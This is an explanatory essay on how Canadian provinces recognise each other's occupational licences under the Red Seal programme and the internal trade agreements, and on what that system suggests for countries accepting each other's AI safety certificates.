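# Mutual Recognition of Licences in Canada as a Model for AI Safety Certificates

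## What does it mean for one government to recognise another's licence?

Mutual recognition is an arrangement in which governments accept each other's approvals even though the rules behind them may differ. Within Canada, the ten provinces and three territories license their own electricians, nurses, teachers and accountants, but a worker licensed in one can generally get the same licence in another by applying for it, with no new training or exam. It is harder to say whether countries could treat each other's AI safety certificates the same way, and the answer depends a good deal on what "recognise" means.

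An electrician with a trade certificate from Nova Scotia who finds construction work in Ontario needs Ontario's authorisation before she can start. Construction electrician is one of 23 trades, out of 144, that require it, according to the Government of Ontario's *Compulsory trades and enforcement*. Under Skilled Trades Ontario's *Recognized Canadian Certificates Application Guide* (2023), she must send the agency a form, a copy of her certificate, photo identification and a verification fee of $50 plus tax. The agency then asks Nova Scotia whether the certificate is valid and checks that it covers the same trade in both provinces. If so, she pays a further fee and gets an Ontario certificate without Ontario testing her skills.

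### Why she needs a second licence at all

Governments license occupations largely because most people can't judge a wiring job or a diagnosis until something goes wrong. The C.D. Howe Institute (2024), a Canadian policy think tank, argues that professionals often know so much more than their customers that public standards are warranted. It also found that licensing had spread well beyond the traditional professions, and that more occupations required accreditation, registration or licensure in 2020 than ever before.

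The provinces do most occupational licensing in Canada, including for electricians. The Constitution Act, 1867 (Government of Canada) gives them authority over "Property and Civil Rights in the Province", which includes contracts, property and professions, according to *Reference re Securities Act (2011)* (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2012). The federal government regulates some occupations itself, and since 1 January 2026 the *Free Trade and Labour Mobility in Canada Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 2025) has required its regulators to accept provincial licences too.

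The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution, gives citizens and permanent residents the right "to pursue the gaining of a livelihood in any province". But this right is subject to a province's general laws, unless those laws discriminate mainly by province of residence. Department of Justice Canada's commentary on the provision, *Section 6*, describes how the Supreme Court has applied it. In 1989 the Court sided with out-of-province lawyers whom Alberta's rules had kept from practising there on a viable basis. In 1995 it upheld a Prince Edward Island law that reserved public accountancy for members of the island's own institute, because the restriction applied to everyone, including islanders.

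Courts would almost certainly strike down a rule barring Nova Scotians from electrical work in Ontario, but a rule requiring newcomers and Ontarians alike to take Ontario's exam would stand. *The Charter and Economic Integration in Canada*, on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, similarly explains that a worker may work in another province but must first meet its requirements. The Supreme Court widened the mobility right in 2026, in a case about Newfoundland and Labrador's pandemic travel ban. According to the court's *Case in Brief*, the judges found a broader violation than the trial judge had, but one that the pandemic justified. That case was about crossing a provincial border, and according to the ministry's commentary, which takes the ruling into account, provinces may still regulate professions if they do so without regard to residence.

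An agreement between governments therefore spares the electrician an exam. The labour mobility chapter of the Canadian Free Trade Agreement (CFTA), which begins at *Article 700*, requires each province to license workers whom another province has licensed, with exceptions. The CFTA replaced the Agreement on Internal Trade in 2017, but the obligation has had its present form since 2009.

### Licences, certificates and endorsements

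A licence is legal permission from a regulator to practise an occupation. The regulator, or regulatory authority, may be a ministry, a government agency or a professional college, which is a body the province has given the power to regulate a profession. A voluntary certificate shows that someone has a skill but isn't needed for the work. In Ontario, construction and industrial electricians hold similar-looking certificates, but only construction electricians need one to work, so only theirs functions as a licence.

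An endorsement is an extra mark on a certificate. The important one in Canada is the Red Seal, which shows that a tradesperson has passed a common interprovincial exam.

Canadian usage blurs these terms. In the definitions of the Canadian Free Trade Agreement's *Chapter Thirteen*, a "certified" worker is one who holds a certificate, licence, registration or other official recognition from a regulator, so the word covers both permission to work and proof of skill. Sometimes different bodies grant the permission and certify the skill. In British Columbia, SkilledTradesBC grants trade certificates, while Technical Safety BC controls the licensing of electricians.

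The home regulator issues the licence, and the host regulator receives the request to accept it. Recognition requires both, so a worker from a province that doesn't regulate her occupation has no licence for the host to accept and must qualify from scratch, however long she has practised. Only some provinces regulate psychotherapists, for example, according to the Forum of Labour Market Ministers' *FAQ for Workers* (2026), which Canada's federal, provincial and territorial governments publish together. Apprentices also fall outside the scheme, because no regulator has yet decided that they are competent.

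### Three ways to deal with differing rules

If Nova Scotia and Ontario train and test electricians differently, Ontario can examine every electrician who arrives from Nova Scotia, agree with Nova Scotia on one standard for both provinces, or leave the difference alone and accept Nova Scotia's licensing decisions.

Re-examination requires no trust in anyone else's regulator. Ontario still uses something like it for experienced tradespeople without a Canadian certificate, with Skilled Trades Ontario assessing each person's skills and qualifications. Workers pay fees and lose time at each border, and the host's examiners repeat work that other examiners have done. A province can also use re-examination to quietly shield its own electricians from competition, by setting a hard exam and rarely holding it.

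Harmonisation means that governments adopt the same standard or the same test. This requires less trust than recognition, though each government still has to believe that the others run the common test honestly. Negotiating it is difficult, because thirteen governments must agree on what an electrician should know, agree again when the technology changes, and give up some of their freedom to require more. Progress was slow in Western Europe, where a huge legislative effort to harmonise the market achieved no major goals until the early 1980s, according to Cantore's *How Does it Feel to Be on Your Own?*, a study of recognition agreements in services. After a 1985 white paper, the European Community turned towards recognition instead.

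Cantore uses the political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis's definition of mutual recognition, under which a seller who may lawfully sell something in one participating jurisdiction may sell it in all the others without complying with their rules. Governments that agree to mutual recognition transfer regulatory authority, wholly or in part, from the host jurisdiction to the home jurisdiction.

That transfer makes recognition easy for the worker but demanding for the host province. Ontario has to trust Nova Scotia to set a good enough standard, apply it when examining workers, and report any certificate it suspends or revokes, so Ontario's residents rely on officials they can't vote out. If one province lets its standard slip, all the others are affected, and workers have a reason to get their first licence wherever it is easiest.

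Cantore finds that recognition agreements in the twentieth century were typically between parties that shared a language, a region or strong cultural ties. By May 2009, members of the World Trade Organization had notified it of 106 bilateral recognition agreements in services and 16 with more than two parties. They had also notified it of 12 cases of unilateral recognition, in which a country accepts foreign qualifications without asking for anything in return.

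A government can combine these approaches. Under the CFTA, each province keeps the right to set its own occupational standards but must accept other provinces' licences. The provinces also agree to adopt common standards where possible and practical.

### How much the host accepts

Even governments that agree to recognise each other can mean quite different things by it.

The most cautious form of recognition is to accept a test report. The host treats the home body's findings as evidence but makes its own decision under its own rules. A regulator can, for example, rely on a foreign inspection of a drug factory and still refuse to approve the drug. The European Medicines Agency uses "mutual recognition agreement" in roughly this sense, to mean an agreement between two regulators to recognise each other's "assessments, inspections or reviews".

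Accepting a certificate goes further, because the host adopts the home regulator's conclusion as well as its evidence. This is the basic Canadian rule, which officials call certificate-to-certificate recognition. The host still issues its own licence and keeps some control through it. The Forum of Labour Market Ministers' *A Worker's Guide to Labour Mobility* (2025) lists examples of what a host may ask for, including proof of insurance, a criminal background check and knowledge of local law. If our electrician also wanted Ontario's separate Master Electrician licence, she could work on a provisional licence for six months, but would then have to pass an exam focused on Ontario (Electrical Safety Authority, *Out of Province Master Electrician (ME) Licence*). Once licensed, a worker must also follow the host's continuing rules. According to the Forum's *FAQ for Regulatory Authorities* (2026),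 hosts may not require their own professional development courses as a condition of entry, but they can expect workers to take them afterwards.

With market access, the host requires no approval of its own. The Government of Québec, for example, lets electricians, plumbers, steamfitters and refrigeration mechanics with valid Ontario certificates work there without a Québec one. The CFTA permits market access but doesn't require it. Nicolaïdis's definition of mutual recognition describes market access, so the Canadian obligation falls somewhat short of it. Ontario has recently moved part of the way towards market access. According to the Government of Ontario's *Labour mobility between provinces and territories*, most people licensed elsewhere in Canada, outside health care, can start work within ten business days of sending in their documents and have six months to complete the full application.

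### The same vocabulary for AI

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves, such as whether a chatbot will give someone working instructions for making a nerve agent. The evaluation produces a result, and it becomes part of a conformity assessment when somebody compares that result with a requirement. The Canadian Free Trade Agreement defines conformity assessment broadly, with ordinary goods and services in mind, as any procedure for determining whether a product or service meets the relevant standards or technical regulations, including testing, inspection, evaluation and approval.

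Accreditation is formal confirmation that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial. Its nearest Canadian counterpart is the provincial law that authorises a professional college to judge who is fit to practise. An AI safety certificate is a formal statement by a competent body that an AI model, system or developer meets a stated safety requirement. It matters which of these is certified, because a certificate for a company's safety procedures may provide little information about a particular model.

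An invented example shows why it matters whether a country accepts another's test reports, accepts its certificates or grants market access. Country A requires a model to refuse at least 95 of 100 dangerous requests, and country B requires 99. A model refuses 97, and A certifies it. If B accepts only A's test report, it rejects the model. If B has agreed to accept A's certificates, it must approve the model even though it would have failed under B's own rule. If B has granted market access, the developer can start selling there without applying to B. B trusts A's laboratory in all three cases, but in the last two it also accepts A's judgement about how much safety is enough, which is more a political judgement than a technical one.

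How does the Canadian system get provinces to accept each other's licences, and how well has it worked? Would the same rules work between countries for AI safety certificates, when the countries' standards differ? The Canadian case may make mutual recognition look easier than it would be for AI. Most regulated occupations have similar standards from province to province, as the Government of Ontario points out, and this makes recognition easier. Countries writing AI rules may start much further apart. The point about psychotherapists also applies, since a country that issues no certificates has nothing for the others to accept.

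### Two devices that people confuse

Using Canada as a model requires separating the Red Seal from the trade agreements, which official sources don't always do. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador tells tradespeople that a Red Seal endorsement permits them to work in other provinces without further exams. A Red Seal electrician is spared another exam, but so, generally, is a certified electrician without the seal, and in both cases the reason is the CFTA. The Red Seal Program itself warns that the endorsement shows only that someone has passed the exam and is not evidence of a province's permission to carry on a trade. The Government of Québec, in *Facilitating Interprovincial Mobility Through the Red Seal Program*, correctly says that tradespeople can work elsewhere with or without the endorsement, but recommends having one because it eases the process.

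In the terms above, the Red Seal is harmonisation and the labour mobility chapter is mutual recognition. They overlap because most provinces use the Red Seal exam as their own final exam in the trades that have one, so the certificate a host province must accept is often based on the same exam it uses itself. The overlap is only partial. In 2023 Ontario matched 52 Red Seal trades and 21 trades without a Red Seal with their equivalents in other provinces. The CFTA also covers nurses, teachers and accountants, whereas the Red Seal covers only trades.

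## What does the Red Seal certify, and how is the national standard set?

The Red Seal predates the first internal trade agreement by 36 years and grew out of an attempt to write down what tradespeople do. In 1952 the first National Conference on Apprenticeship in Trades and Industries met in Ottawa and recommended that the federal, provincial and territorial governments work together to analyse a number of skilled occupations, according to the Red Seal Program's *History of Red Seal Standards*. The first common standards followed in 1958 or 1959, depending on the account. The first endorsements went to apprentices in vehicle body repair in 1959, according to the Canadian Council of Directors of Apprenticeship's *CCDA 2015 Annual Review* (2015). Québec joined in 1971 and Nunavut in 1999, while the other provinces and territories had taken part since 1952.

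### Who runs the programme

The Canadian Council of Directors of Apprenticeship is made up of the officials who run apprenticeship in each province and territory, plus federal representatives. In 2015 it had one member for each of the thirteen provinces and territories and two from Employment and Social Development Canada, the federal department for jobs and training. The Council decides which trades get Red Seal status, and a sub-committee plans the standards and exams. The department sponsors a secretariat that supports the Council.

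The provinces oversee apprenticeships, hold the exams and issue the certificates, and the seal goes on the provincial certificate. The federal government helps to run the national credential but can't award it.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Team Canada Strong* (2026) describes an $8 billion federal plan to recruit and train 80,000 to 100,000 new Red Seal workers by 2030-31. The plan includes online exams, digital logbooks and a single national apprentice number. When the Forum of Labour Market Ministers met in Halifax in 2026, ministers stressed that the plan's success depended on respecting provincial jurisdiction.

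### Writing the standard

Each Red Seal trade has an occupational standard that describes the trade's tasks and the skills and knowledge they require. The Red Seal Program's *Red Seal Occupational Standards Development Process* describes how these standards are developed.

First, every provincial and territorial apprenticeship authority nominates people for a national workshop. Unions and employer associations with a stake in the trade can each nominate someone too. Most participants are working tradespeople, and some teach apprentices. Over several sessions they discuss what people in the trade do and need to know, and they write a first draft of the standard.

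The authorities and national organisations then invite people to comment on the draft in an online survey that runs for two months. After that, the apprenticeship authorities convene their own committees of experts to review the survey responses and the whole text. Programme staff organise the material throughout, and the finished standard goes on the Red Seal website.

So the provinces choose many of the authors and check the result, but people who do the job write most of the standard. One stated aim is to identify the tasks that workers perform in every province and territory. Agreement is probably much easier because the standard mostly describes work that electricians in Halifax and Calgary already do in similar ways. Anyone drafting a common safety test for AI models would have far less settled practice to describe.

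In 2015 the Council replaced the National Occupational Analysis with the Red Seal Occupational Standard, which added learning outcomes and the level of performance that industry expects. Trades switched to the new format as their standards came up for renewal, and 25 had switched by the end of 2020, according to the Canadian Council of Directors of Apprenticeship's *2020 Annual Review* (2021). Employment and Social Development Canada counted eight finished standards in its results report for 2024-25. At that rate, each of today's 54 Red Seal trades would get a new standard roughly every seven years. That may be quick enough for plumbing, but AI developers replace their models within months.

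### Turning it into an exam

Tradespeople also help write the questions, at "item bank" workshops. An item bank is a stock of questions that exams can draw from. The Council held twelve of these workshops in 2015 and released 30 new exams for nine trades that year. A trade evidently has several versions of its exam, which presumably limits how much a candidate can learn from someone who took it recently.

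Each question on a Red Seal exam matches a sub-task in the standard, according to an exam guide from Kwantlen Polytechnic University in British Columbia. The programme also publishes the number of questions for each task. The Red Seal Program's *Welder*, a guide to that trade's exam, lists 54 questions on welding processes: 18 on shielded metal arc welding (ordinary "stick" welding), 18 on methods that feed a continuous wire, 13 on gas tungsten arc welding and 5 on submerged arc welding.

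The exam format is the same in every trade. According to the Red Seal Program's *Overview of the Red Seal Examination*, candidates have up to four hours to answer 100 to 150 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, and need 70% to pass. Some questions involve calculations or diagrams, and candidates may get a code book or a formula sheet. Provinces set the number of attempts allowed and the wait between them, but everyone must complete an approved course before a third attempt.

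In 2015, about 40,100 people wrote 49,100 exams and passed 59% of them. The pass rate was 77% for apprentices and 59% for "trade qualifiers", who have long experience in a trade but never did an apprenticeship in it.

### What a pass shows

The exam tests knowledge, so a welder can pass it without welding anything in front of an examiner. Because the 70% pass mark applies to the whole paper, she could also get all five submerged arc questions wrong and still pass comfortably.

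The evidence that she can weld comes from her training. About 85% of an apprenticeship takes place on the job and 15% in class, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Apprenticeship and the Skilled Trades* (2025). The Saskatchewan Apprenticeship and Trade Certification Commission's *Red Seal Written Examination Study Guide 2025* (2025) explains that candidates in the province need both full trade time and an exam pass to get a journeyperson certificate, which marks a fully qualified tradesperson. A certificate with a Red Seal is therefore better evidence than the exam alone. But each province checks the other requirements under its own rules, and Statistics Canada's *New registrations, certifications and pathway indicators of registered apprentices in Canada, 2024* (2025) notes that these vary.

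The seal also doesn't show whether its holder needs a licence. Each province decides which trades are compulsory, so a welder's certificate might be a licence in one province and an optional proof of skill in another, with the same seal on it in both. The programme therefore tells anyone checking a tradesperson's certification to ask the provincial authority.

### The trades and provinces it misses

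Provinces and territories have designated more than 300 trades for apprenticeship, according to the Red Seal Program's *Trades in Canada*, and 54 of them are Red Seal trades. These account for about 80% of apprentices because the Council picks trades that are common to most provinces. There were 57 Red Seal trades in 2015, before the Council merged two kinds of mobile crane operator into one trade.

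A trade can have Red Seal status nationally without having it in every province. Newfoundland and Labrador's *List of Designated Trades* separates Red Seal trades from purely provincial ones and marks trades in which people can apply to write a certification exam in the province but can't train there.

A province can belong to the Red Seal programme and make little use of it. Québec takes part and has a seat on the Council, but it issued only 19 endorsements in 2020, when Ontario issued 5,538. This suggests that Québec, unlike most provinces, doesn't generally use the Red Seal exam as its own final exam. A Québec electrician can be fully certified without taking it.

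The latest readily available national count, from the 2020 review, is 15,761 endorsements. It was low because the pandemic forced provinces to postpone some exam sittings and put fewer people in each room. In 2015 the figure was 26,336. The total since 1959 had reached 773,800 by the end of 2020. The totals by trade need some care, because the all-time figure for welders is lower in the 2020 review (47,206) than in the 2015 one (50,297), so the Council must have corrected or reclassified something.

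In figures that Statistics Canada released in December 2018, only 44% of new trade certificates had a Red Seal endorsement. A system that relied on the Red Seal alone would have left out more than half of the people who had just qualified.

### Why the exam came before the training

For more than fifty years, apprentices sat a common exam after training that differed from province to province. The name of a trade, the hours it required, and the number of levels in its classes could all vary. In 2014 the Council committed to bringing the provinces' systems closer together.

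SkilledTradesBC's *Pan-Canadian Harmonization Initiative* lists four things the effort covers: the trade's name, the number of training levels, the total hours and the content of technical training. The aim for content is only to make training "more consistent", chiefly by teaching topics in a similar order, so an apprentice in Manitoba may still learn some things differently from one in British Columbia.

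The Council started with the largest trades because it wanted to cover 80% of apprentices by 2020. By the end of that year, the participating provinces and territories had agreed on 40 trades, which covered over 95% of their apprentices, and had made or begun making the changes in 32 of them. The count has since risen to 47 trades and almost 99% of apprentices, according to the Red Seal Program's *Red Seal Occupational Standards Updates*.

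It makes sense that a shared exam came before shared training, because far more people have a say in training. To share an exam, governments only have to agree on what a qualified person should know at the end. Sharing a training system means changing how long apprentices work before they qualify, when employers have to release them for class, and what colleges teach in each block. In British Columbia, for example, SkilledTradesBC surveys every registered sponsor in a trade (usually an employer who has taken on an apprentice) about the trade's name, levels and hours before the province makes any recommendation on it.

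A common exam helps people who want to move after they finish training, and for decades their difficulty moving was the more obvious problem. Differences in training mostly hurt apprentices who move partway through, because their second year may not match the second year in the place they move to. The Council expects harmonised training to make it easier for them to move and to help more apprentices finish.

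This part of the Canadian record is encouraging for AI because governments have shared a test for decades without first agreeing on how people should prepare for it. Countries might likewise agree on how to test a model even if their rules for building and training it differ. The provinces had an easier job, though, since they were testing people who already did much the same work.

### One electrician from start to finish

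Construction electricians have received more seals than workers in any other trade, 139,214 by the end of 2020. The Council finished the trade's first standard in the new format in 2015 and held a workshop on exam questions the same year. The provinces aimed to harmonise training by 2017, and the Council released new exams in 2020. SkilledTradesBC scheduled a review of the standard for September 2022 and expected no change to the trade's name, levels, hours or sequence of training.

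Suppose the Nova Scotian electrician is just starting out. She finds an employer and registers as an apprentice with the province. Apprenticeships in Canada usually last four years, and she spends most of hers working under supervision, with periods in class. Statistics Canada found that, across all trades, only 19.9% of the apprentices due to finish by the end of 2024 had certified on time. Another 49.2% were still registered, and 30.9% had dropped out.

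If an apprentice in Nova Scotia moves to Alberta after two years, harmonised training should let him carry on at roughly the same point. A classmate who stays takes the Red Seal exam under Nova Scotia's supervision. If her version has 100 questions, she needs 70 correct answers to pass. If she gets 74 and has completed her hours and classes, Nova Scotia gives her a certificate with the Red Seal on it.

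An Ontario contractor knows what the Red Seal means even if he has never heard of the college a worker from another province attended. Under the trade agreements, Ontario's regulator would generally have to license that worker even without the seal.

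## How do the trade agreements make provinces accept each other's licences?

From 1995, Canada's governments asked regulators to compare standards and sign recognition agreements, one occupation at a time. Progress was slow, and in 2009 the governments replaced the comparisons with a general duty to accept each other's licences. The CFTA keeps that duty, under which Ontario would license our electrician without a Red Seal.

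### Comparing standards, one occupation at a time

The Agreement on Internal Trade (AIT) took effect on 1 July 1995, according to the Internal Trade Secretariat's consolidated edition, *Agreement on Internal Trade*. The agreement's labour mobility chapter generally barred provinces from reserving licences for their own residents and required them to base licensing mainly on competence.

From the start, each province had to automatically recognise anyone in a regulated trade who held a Red Seal. The governments named the Red Seal as their main way of recognising trade qualifications, which may be why official sources still confuse it with recognition under the trade agreements. Certified tradespeople without the seal had no right to automatic recognition, and neither did nurses or teachers.

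Under the AIT's procedure for everyone else, governments first looked for occupations whose standards they could readily agree were much alike. In those occupations, a worker who met one province's standard was treated as meeting the other's, with no further exam. Where the governments knew too little about the standards or suspected large differences, experts in the occupation would measure how similar the standards were. As an example, the AIT suggested that 80% similarity might count as a high level of commonality and 60% to 80% as moderate. The experts were to compare skills and the scope of the work but ignore differences in training methods, because people can become competent in different ways.

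If the score was high, the host province had to accept the other province's workers. With a moderate or low score, the host could keep assessing them against its own standard, but it was supposed to give them credit for what they already knew, for example by offering a missing module or a period of supervised work.

This required a lot of work from the regulators. Twelve provinces and territories make 66 pairs, so fifty occupations could in principle involve 3,300 comparisons, and someone would have to redo some of them whenever a standard changed. An overlap figure like 80% also doesn't show how much the differences matter. Two nursing standards could match on nine tasks out of ten and differ on the one most likely to kill a patient. Similarly, two AI safety standards could overlap just as much but have different requirements concerning nerve agents.

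Regulators usually wrote the results into a mutual recognition agreement for their occupation. Grady and Macmillan (2007) write in *Inter-Provincial Barriers to Labour Mobility in Canada*, a background paper for a federal round table, that the AIT didn't require these agreements, but that they made the AIT much easier to apply. Governments had limited control over the process. Many regulators are professional colleges, and a government at first only had to "seek" a college's compliance. It had to compel the college only if the college didn't comply voluntarily within a reasonable time.

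In February 1999 the first ministers, except Québec's, set a deadline of 1 July 2001 for carrying out the whole chapter. Several occupations missed it, and their regulators were still negotiating in 2007. Grady and Macmillan report the status in January 2007 of 50 occupations outside the skilled trades that more than one province or territory regulated. All the regulators had signed the agreement for their occupation in 16 cases, and most had signed in 30. The other four (social workers, community planners, podiatrists and hunting guides) had no agreement.

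Most of the 30 incomplete agreements lacked only one or two signatures. But they included those for teachers, registered nurses and engineers, who made up nearly half of the 1.7 million workers in the regulated occupations that Grady and Macmillan counted. A teacher had no agreement to rely on if either her old province or her new one hadn't signed.

### What happened to people who applied

In the winter of 2004/05 a group of federal, provincial and territorial officials surveyed 425 regulators about how they were treating workers from elsewhere in Canada, and 392 replied. These regulators had received 12,953 applicants in the year to 30 September 2004. They licensed 8,386 of them (65%) and refused 4,567 (35%).

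Acceptance rates varied widely between occupations. Eight of the 50 had rates of 86% or more, 23 were between 59% and 85%, and 18 were at 50% or lower, with the lowest at 4%. In the same survey, 71% of regulators said their standards had a lot in common with those of other provinces, so it's odd that regulators overall turned away more than one applicant in three. This is partly because most applicants in the occupations with low rates hadn't applied under a recognition agreement. Two of those occupations also had unusually large numbers of applicants.

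But the 35% figure is a weak measure of unfair treatment. Officials didn't ask why regulators had refused people, so Grady and Macmillan could not tell whether the refusals were justified. They also suspected that some refusals were really delays, and they found the rates hard to interpret. There was only one year of data, so it could not show a trend. The survey also missed anyone who had looked at the requirements and given up.

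Grady and Macmillan considered the number of refusals small. The people refused amounted to 1.7% of those who moved between provinces that year, and the share would still be low if it were doubled to allow for people who never applied. That is a reasonable way to judge what licensing rules cost the whole economy. But about four-fifths of Canadian jobs were outside the regulated occupations, so most of those migrants never needed a licence. The one-in-three chance of refusal, though roughly measured, is more relevant to a nurse or teacher thinking of moving.

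Engineers could get their licences accepted much more easily. *Improving Labour Market Integration and Interprovincial Mobility for Immigrants Holding Foreign Credentials*, a University of Manitoba study by Melchers and Schwartz, describes the engineering regulators' own mobility agreement. An engineer had to be in good standing, have no past discipline, and let the home regulator release information about both. The host regulator kept the right to review anyone's qualifications, but over nine years regulators used it to refuse only 238 of about 17,000 applicants, or 1.4%.

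So the AIT's first approach could work well when a profession's regulators wanted it to. The engineering regulators had accepted each other's licences largely without comparing individual workers, while keeping an exception for doubtful cases. Less willing regulators could go on comparing for years, and the workers harmed by the delay could do little to hurry them.

### British Columbia and Alberta try a simpler rule

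The AIT's *Final Provisions* allowed two or more governments to sign a more liberal arrangement if they disclosed the details to the other governments at least 60 days ahead and were prepared to let them join within a reasonable time.

British Columbia and Alberta signed the Trade, Investment and Labour Mobility Agreement (TILMA) in April 2006. Its general rule was that each province must recognise a worker whom the other's regulator had certified for the occupation, even if the regulators had not first found their standards similar. TILMA also covered everything its text didn't exclude, whereas the Agreement on Internal Trade (AIT) covered only what its text included.

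Workers in Red Seal trades could benefit from the rule at once, but the two governments listed more than 60 other occupations as transitional and gave themselves until 1 April 2009 to reconcile their requirements. Grady and Macmillan note that the listed restrictions could stay in place if the governments failed to do so. A host province could still test newcomers on local law, as long as the test wasn't demanding enough to amount to a material exam.

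Land agents show why the two provinces wanted some room to require extra training. In Alberta, a land agent negotiates oil and gas rights with private landowners. In British Columbia, the oil and gas is more likely to be under Crown land, so an agent from there may never have done this part of the job. Requiring extra training may be sensible in her case because the work itself differs. It would be harder to defend if she had done the same work and only taken a different course.

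Critics worried that political pressure to recognise licences would start a race to the bottom. Grady and Macmillan answered that either government could withhold recognition until the two had agreed on standards. That option protects standards, but a province that used it often would have to go back to comparing them.

TILMA became the model for the whole country. According to Melchers and Schwartz, the British Columbia government said that the AIT's revised labour mobility provisions "largely duplicate" TILMA's. In July 2010 a wider agreement that included Saskatchewan replaced TILMA and kept the same basic rule. Because the AIT allowed smaller groups of provinces to make their own agreements, two willing provinces had been able to try an idea that the governments might not all have accepted at the start.

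### Who has to prove what

Ministers had set 1 April 2009 as a new deadline for every regulated occupation to comply with the AIT. In January 2009 the premiers agreed to amend the agreement, according to the Canadian Psychological Association's *Amendments to Agreement on Internal Trade*, and the amended labour mobility chapter followed in August. Officials also decided that the "reasonable period" for voluntary compliance was over after some fifteen years, and governments now had to make their regulators comply.

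The amended chapter introduced certificate-to-certificate recognition, under which a host province can't require material additional training, experience, exams or assessments. In *Labour Mobility at Work*, the Labour Mobility Coordinating Group's review of the first five years, federal, provincial and territorial officials estimated that the rule covered nearly 400 professions and skilled trades. They also wrote that the burden of proof had moved to the province, which now had to show why a certified worker was not qualified.

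Suppose Province A requires 1,000 hours of supervised practice in an occupation, Province B requires 800, and a worker licensed in B applies for a licence in A.

Under the 1995 procedure, A's regulator could treat the missing 200 hours as a sign that the standards were not close enough, and assess her against its own standard until someone established that they were. If the two regulators never compared their rules, she had to qualify again from the start to work in A.

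Since 2009 A's regulator has had to accept her licence unless A's government can justify an extra requirement. Article 707 of the Canadian Free Trade Agreement keeps this rule. The missing 200 hours aren't enough by themselves, because the government has to demonstrate that a difference in education, training or experience leaves workers with "an actual material deficiency in skill, area of knowledge, or ability". It might show that nurses in A put in a type of line that nurses in B never learn to handle. If nobody in A does that work, the worker from B gets her licence.

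Delay therefore now helps the worker. A regulator cannot hold her back over a difference in standards unless it collects evidence and persuades its government to approve an extra requirement.

The officials' review described regulators as compelled to trust each other's "due diligence". Compulsion describes the arrangement more accurately than trust does, because province A's regulator must issue the licence even if it thinks province B's standard is too low.

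Melchers and Schwartz describe a national medical qualification, the Licentiate of the Medical Council of Canada, that some provinces required and Alberta did not. Under the 2009 rule, a doctor could qualify in Alberta without it, move to a province that required it of its own graduates, and get a licence there. Some in the profession feared that the province with the most flexible rules would set the standard for all of Canada. Licences were also hard to match between provinces, because Canada had at least 120 registration categories for doctors.

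Melchers and Schwartz reply that no provincial government would put its own residents at risk by setting careless standards. They think professional colleges are more likely to demand too much, to protect incomes or prestige. This argument is persuasive for doctors, most of whom presumably treat patients in the province that licensed them. It would be weaker if a province licensed many people who intended to work elsewhere, because other provinces' residents would then bear most of the risk. A country that certified AI models mainly for export might be in that position.

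### A nurse applies under the current text

The CFTA replaced the AIT on 1 July 2017, and the Internal Trade Secretariat's *Canadian Free Trade Agreement* (2025) lists amendments in 2019 and 2024. Further amendments tightened the rules on labour mobility. Ministers ratified them on 27 August 2026, according to the Committee on Internal Trade's *Communiqué* (2026).

Imagine a nurse who trained in Manila, spent two years getting Manitoba to accept her training, and became a registered nurse there. She now wants to work in Saskatchewan.

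Article 705(1) gives her the right to a Saskatchewan licence on application because she holds a Manitoba licence, regardless of her Philippine training. Manitoba's decision that her nursing school was good enough in effect applies across the country. Saskatchewan's regulator can't reopen it, and the Forum of Labour Market Ministers tells regulators so directly.

Before 2009, workers like her had much the same formal right once a first province had accepted their qualifications, but it doesn't seem to have helped them much. In the 2004/05 survey, regulators licensed 815 of the 1,590 applicants who had trained abroad (51%), compared with 67% of other applicants. The survey doesn't show why the rates differed.

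The same article applies to tradespeople, with or without a Red Seal, and now specifies that "occupation" includes a skilled trade. In 1995, tradespeople gained recognition through the Red Seal. The 2009 text still declared Red Seal holders qualified everywhere, alongside the general rule. The current article on certification doesn't mention the Red Seal.

**What Saskatchewan can ask for.** Article 705(2) is a closed list, and the regulator may use an item on it only if the item is necessary to the certification process. The regulator can ask for:

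- her name, contact details, photo identification, a fee, her consent to the exchange of information, and a declaration that what she has stated is true;
- proof from Manitoba's regulator that she is certified and in good standing, and details of any restriction on her licence;
- insurance or some other financial security;
- evidence of good character, such as a police check or information on complaints and discipline;
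- a demonstration that she knows the rules specific to Saskatchewan.

The province's labour market minister can approve requirements that aren't on the list, but the government has to notify the Forum in writing, and the addition can't involve material training, experience or testing. A transcript from her nursing school or a reference from her old ward isn't on the list, so the regulator would need the minister's approval to require either.

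The regulator also can't treat her more harshly than its own applicants. It can't demand a police check from Manitobans if it doesn't demand something similar from nurses who qualified in Saskatchewan, and it can't charge her a higher fee unless her application costs more to process. The regulator or the province has to publish the requirements, fees and appeal process online.

The local-knowledge item is the least clear. According to Melchers and Schwartz, the 2009 guidelines accepted a signed statement that a worker had read the local legislation, but treated an exam on it as a material requirement. The Forum of Labour Market Ministers now lists a jurisprudence exam, a test on local law, as something a regulator may use, but the CFTA still rules out material exams. A short test on Saskatchewan's nursing rules is therefore probably fine, while one that needed months of study probably isn't,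 but the agreement doesn't specify the limit.

A nurse moving from Manitoba to another province won't have to sit an English test if she passed an equivalent one to get her licence there. Article 705 lets the new province's regulator look more closely at her application in a few cases, such as when she has a disciplinary record or hasn't nursed for a long time.

Under Article 705(8), the regulator must decide and tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Suppose a worker licensed in Manitoba applies in Saskatchewan on 1 March, and Manitoba's letter confirming her good standing arrives on 22 March. If the Saskatchewan regulator requires that letter, the 30 days presumably run from 22 March, so it has until 21 April to decide. She could then wait 51 days without anyone missing the deadline. Article 705 sets no time limit for the home regulator's paperwork.

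Governments still disagree about whether 30 days is the right limit. Most have adopted or hope to adopt a limit of ten business days, but Québec prefers 30 days. According to the Committee on Internal Trade's *Communiqué* (2026) of 4 December, Québec considers that the 30-day rule balances labour mobility with public protection and the province's French language requirements.

### Keeping standards close and counting applications

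Provinces can still set their own standards, but Article 706 requires a province to notify the others and let them comment before adopting or changing one. The Forum of Labour Market Ministers advises regulators to do this while the change is still a draft and to allow about a month for comments. It also wants notice of changes to an occupation's scope or licence categories.

Provinces can't veto changes to each other's licensing standards. Manitoba could shorten its nursing training over Saskatchewan's objections, and Saskatchewan would have to keep licensing Manitoba's nurses unless it could prove a gap in their skills. Advance notice of the change lets Saskatchewan argue against it early and start gathering that proof.

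The chapter in which the provinces promise to use common standards still refers to the Red Seal programme's "National Occupational Analyses", even though the programme began replacing them in 2015 and governments amended the chapter this year. A similar agreement on AI would do better to refer to whatever standard is current than to name one.

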